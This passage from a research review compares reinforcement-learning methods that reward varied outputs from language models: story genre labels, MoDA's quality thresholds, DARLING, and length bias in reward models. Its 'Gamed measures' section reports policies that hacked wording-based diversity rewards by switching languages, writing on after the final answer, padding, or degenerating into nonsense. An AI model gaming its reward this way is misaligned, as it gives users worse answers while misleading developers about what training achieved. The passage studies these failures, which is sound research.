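| Scalar reward plus difference | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

The difference reward recovered about 30% of the variety that training had removed, but somewhat reduced general answer quality. Variety still declined during training, but more slowly than with GRPO. With the scalar reward, the number of clusters rose far above the starting model's, and character style got worse. Cao and colleagues conclude that difference had come to dominate the training signal. A likely reason is that the difference scores always spanned the full range from 0 to 1 in subgroups varied enough to count, even when the quality scores differed little.

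In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) reward variety in specific features of the stories instead of using general measures of distance. A language model labels each story's genre, style and tone, and the reward is higher when the labels are spread more evenly across ten stories written for the same prompt. With three possible tones, for example, the ideal split is four, three and three. The reward is also higher for stories whose characters and places have different names. A story can earn these rewards only if it passes at least two of three quality checks: following the prompt, having an ending, and containing no comments about the writing task.

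Training started with 18 million tokens of fiction and then used GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of nine genres represented in a set of ten stories rose from 21% to 38%, and the share of three styles from 54% to 80%. The average quality score also rose, from 0.92 to 0.99, mostly because more stories had an ending.

The fiction training contributed more of this variety than the rewards did. On a combined diversity score, the starting model got 0.38, the model trained only on fiction 0.57, and the model with both stages 0.71. GRPO without the fiction stage reached 0.45. A group-based reward can only reinforce answers that the policy already samples, so it can add little variety if the starting model always writes the same story. However, only 11% of the stories had an ending after the fiction stage alone, and GRPO was needed to correct this.

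Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also tried replacing the labels with embedding distance. The stories were slightly further apart (0.230 against 0.226), but their styles were no more varied than the starting model's. Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts.

| | Embedding distance | Diversity rated by people (1–5) | Quality rated by people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and quality check | 0.226 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
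| Diversified DPO | 0.236 | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Diversity Quality Optimization | 0.135 | 2.82 | 4.01 |

Diversified DPO had the highest embedding distance, but fewer than 2% of its stories had an ending, and people rated them much less diverse than stories from training with labels. These ratings are the best evidence among these studies that rewarding difference improved variety people could notice. The improvement depended on categories chosen for short stories, and there is no similarly obvious list of categories for a general chat model.

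### Gamed measures and unstable gains

Measures of diversity based on wording are easy to exploit. Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with the share of an answer's four-token sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. On maths, the policy learned to switch languages or to keep writing after its final answer. One solution went on to discuss what the model had learned and how hard the problem was. Accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, below GRPO's 23.4%.

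The formula directly rewards adding such text. If 40% of the sequences in a 100-token answer are unique, adding 100 tokens of entirely new text raises the share to about 70%. On chat prompts, the word-based reward matched DARLING's judged quality but produced 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 for DARLING. Summed token entropy has a similar flaw, as the SetPO paper points out, because longer answers accumulate more of it.

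A strict quality requirement can prevent some of this. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, in which a policy answers each prompt in six numbered roles, such as "You are role 3". A reward model scores five answers from the starting model in advance, and their scores set a threshold for that prompt. A new answer earns a reward for difference only if it reaches the threshold. Difference is the distance to the nearest other answer, so five near-copies still count as similar even if the sixth answer is unusual.

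Experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared this design with simpler ones. Training on quality alone produced less varied answers than assigning roles to the untrained model. Training on difference alone produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the policy answered in its roles. Training on a weighted sum of quality and difference raised variety only slightly at a weight of 1, while weights of 10 and 100 raised it a lot but reduced accuracy in the roles. MoDA had the highest accuracy of any version on general tests, and its answers were much more varied than those from assigning roles alone.

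The threshold alone was not enough to protect quality. MoDA also penalises excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting, and in some runs quality fell without the language penalty. MoDA did not preserve quality on every new task. When the same model reasoned before answering, MoDA raised the embedding distance on NoveltyBench from 0.26 to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

MoDA's varied answers can still look odd. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the starting model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. Four of MoDA's six choices were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These titles all contain "night", which suggests that the policy had learned a narrow way to vary its answers.

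Sampling more answers per group does not reliably improve such training. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy for quality, for distance between answers in the same group, and for distance from the starting model's answers. Going from 8 to 64 answers per group moved the policy further from the starting model, but quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1 out of 100, and the number of distinct clusters among 64 test answers fell from 33.4 to 24.5. Combined measures of quality and variety peaked at 32 answers per group. With larger groups, the policy apparently shifted as a whole to a new, narrower range of answers.

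Albalak and colleagues prefer to keep the answering model frozen and train a separate model to write a short creative hint. Without a reward for distance from the starting model, this method produced 39.5 distinct clusters of answers with a quality of 88.2. When they counted only good answers unlike the starting model's, it produced 16.1 clusters, compared with 6.0 for a policy trained directly on quality and distance within the group.

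Outputs can also grow more different from one another as each one breaks down, and comparing them with one another cannot detect this failure. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let several language models converse for at least 200 rounds and tried 13 ways to keep the conversations varied. Only GRPO with a diversity reward significantly increased the distance between separate conversations. The transcripts showed that the distance grew because each conversation had degenerated into repeating something different, often nonsense.

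### The effect on reward-model bias

Once the replies are all distinct, a difference reward does nothing to oppose length bias, because ten varied replies can all be too long. If they have the same difference score, adding it changes every reward by the same amount, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean reward. Multiplying by it scales every reward equally, so a longer reply still gets a higher reward than an equally good shorter one.

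Rewarding difference might help when the bias also makes answers alike. Suppose a concise answer deserves 3.0 points and gets them, while an equally good answer with 150 extra words gets 3.9 from a reward model with Ensemble B's length bias. If each reward is multiplied by the answer's difference score, the concise answer wins when the long answer's difference score is less than 77% of the concise one's. That could happen if the other answers repeated the long answer's content. But a classifier that compares meaning is designed to ignore superficial changes, so it would not favour an answer just for being concise. Measures based on wording or embeddings may respond more to length and format, but a policy can exploit them by adding irrelevant text.

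DARLING provides a partial test. Li and colleagues trained policies against the same reward model with and without a difference score, and GPT-4o judged the results. They also report AlpacaEval win rates with and without a correction for answer length. A large gap between the two rates suggests that longer answers won partly because of their length. All three trained policies below used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

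| | Win rate, uncorrected | Win rate, corrected for length | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.6% | 31.9% | 0.7 |
| Quality only | 61.2% | 52.6% | 8.6 |
| Quality × difference in meaning (DARLING) | 65.3% | 55.2% | 10.2 |
| Quality × difference in wording | 66.5% | 53.8% | 12.6 |

The difference scores improved the corrected win rate slightly, but the gap was a little larger with both of them, and also in versions that kept the division. This evidence about length is indirect, and GPT-4o may share some of the reward model's other biases, but it gives no sign that rewarding different answers made the policy rely less on length.

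DARLING's sample answers also contain a good deal of padding. One user asked for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from, without the whole thought process. The 70B starting model replied "Amazon" each time. The DARLING policy's four replies named three different shops, but each also explained its choice, in about 30 to 60 words. The difference score did not prevent this padding, though the reward model alone may have caused it, since the example compares DARLING only with the starting model.

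Albalak and colleagues trained two policies against a current Skywork reward model, one with DARLING and the other with DGRPO, which multiplies quality by embedding distance. One policy's answers became longer and the other's shorter. A separate Qwen3 model judged quality.

| | Quality | Distinct clusters in 64 answers | Typical style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.5 | 18.1 | Flowing prose |
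| DARLING | 93.6 | 20.5 | Long and heavily formatted |
| DGRPO | 87.5 | 37.1 | Terse |

How each method used the quality score may explain more of this contrast than the reward for difference. DARLING multiplied the reward model's raw score by a measure of difference, so every extra point for length increased the reward. DGRPO first passed the score through a logistic function centred on −5, which levels off for good answers. Raising a score from 0 to 2 increased its quality factor only from 0.993 to 0.999, so there was almost no incentive to add length. The low centre also suggests that many raw scores were negative. If so, DARLING's multiplication would have favoured copies among those answers, which may be why it added so little variety here.

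This comparison cannot establish the cause, because the two policies were also trained with different measures of difference, and DARLING trained for five times as many passes over the data. Albalak and colleagues also did not include a policy trained on quality alone. But levelling off the quality score is a plausible defence against overoptimization, with or without a reward for difference. MoDA's quality reward levels off in a similar way.

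Other developers control length separately. Cao and colleagues multiply each winning reply's reward by the length of the shortest winner divided by that reply's own length, so a winner twice as long as the shortest has its reward halved. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos added a length penalty for the opposite reason, to stop training from making their stories shorter. Rewards for difference evidently have no consistent effect on length, so a developer may need to correct it in either direction.

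A clean test would train two policies against the same length-biased reward model, one with a difference reward and one without, then compare answer lengths and have people judge quality. None of these studies reports this comparison in its main results. MoDA comes closest on quality, since it scored higher on general tests than a version trained only on the reward model's score. But those tests mostly check facts, reasoning and instruction-following, so they would not show whether an open-ended answer was longer than necessary.
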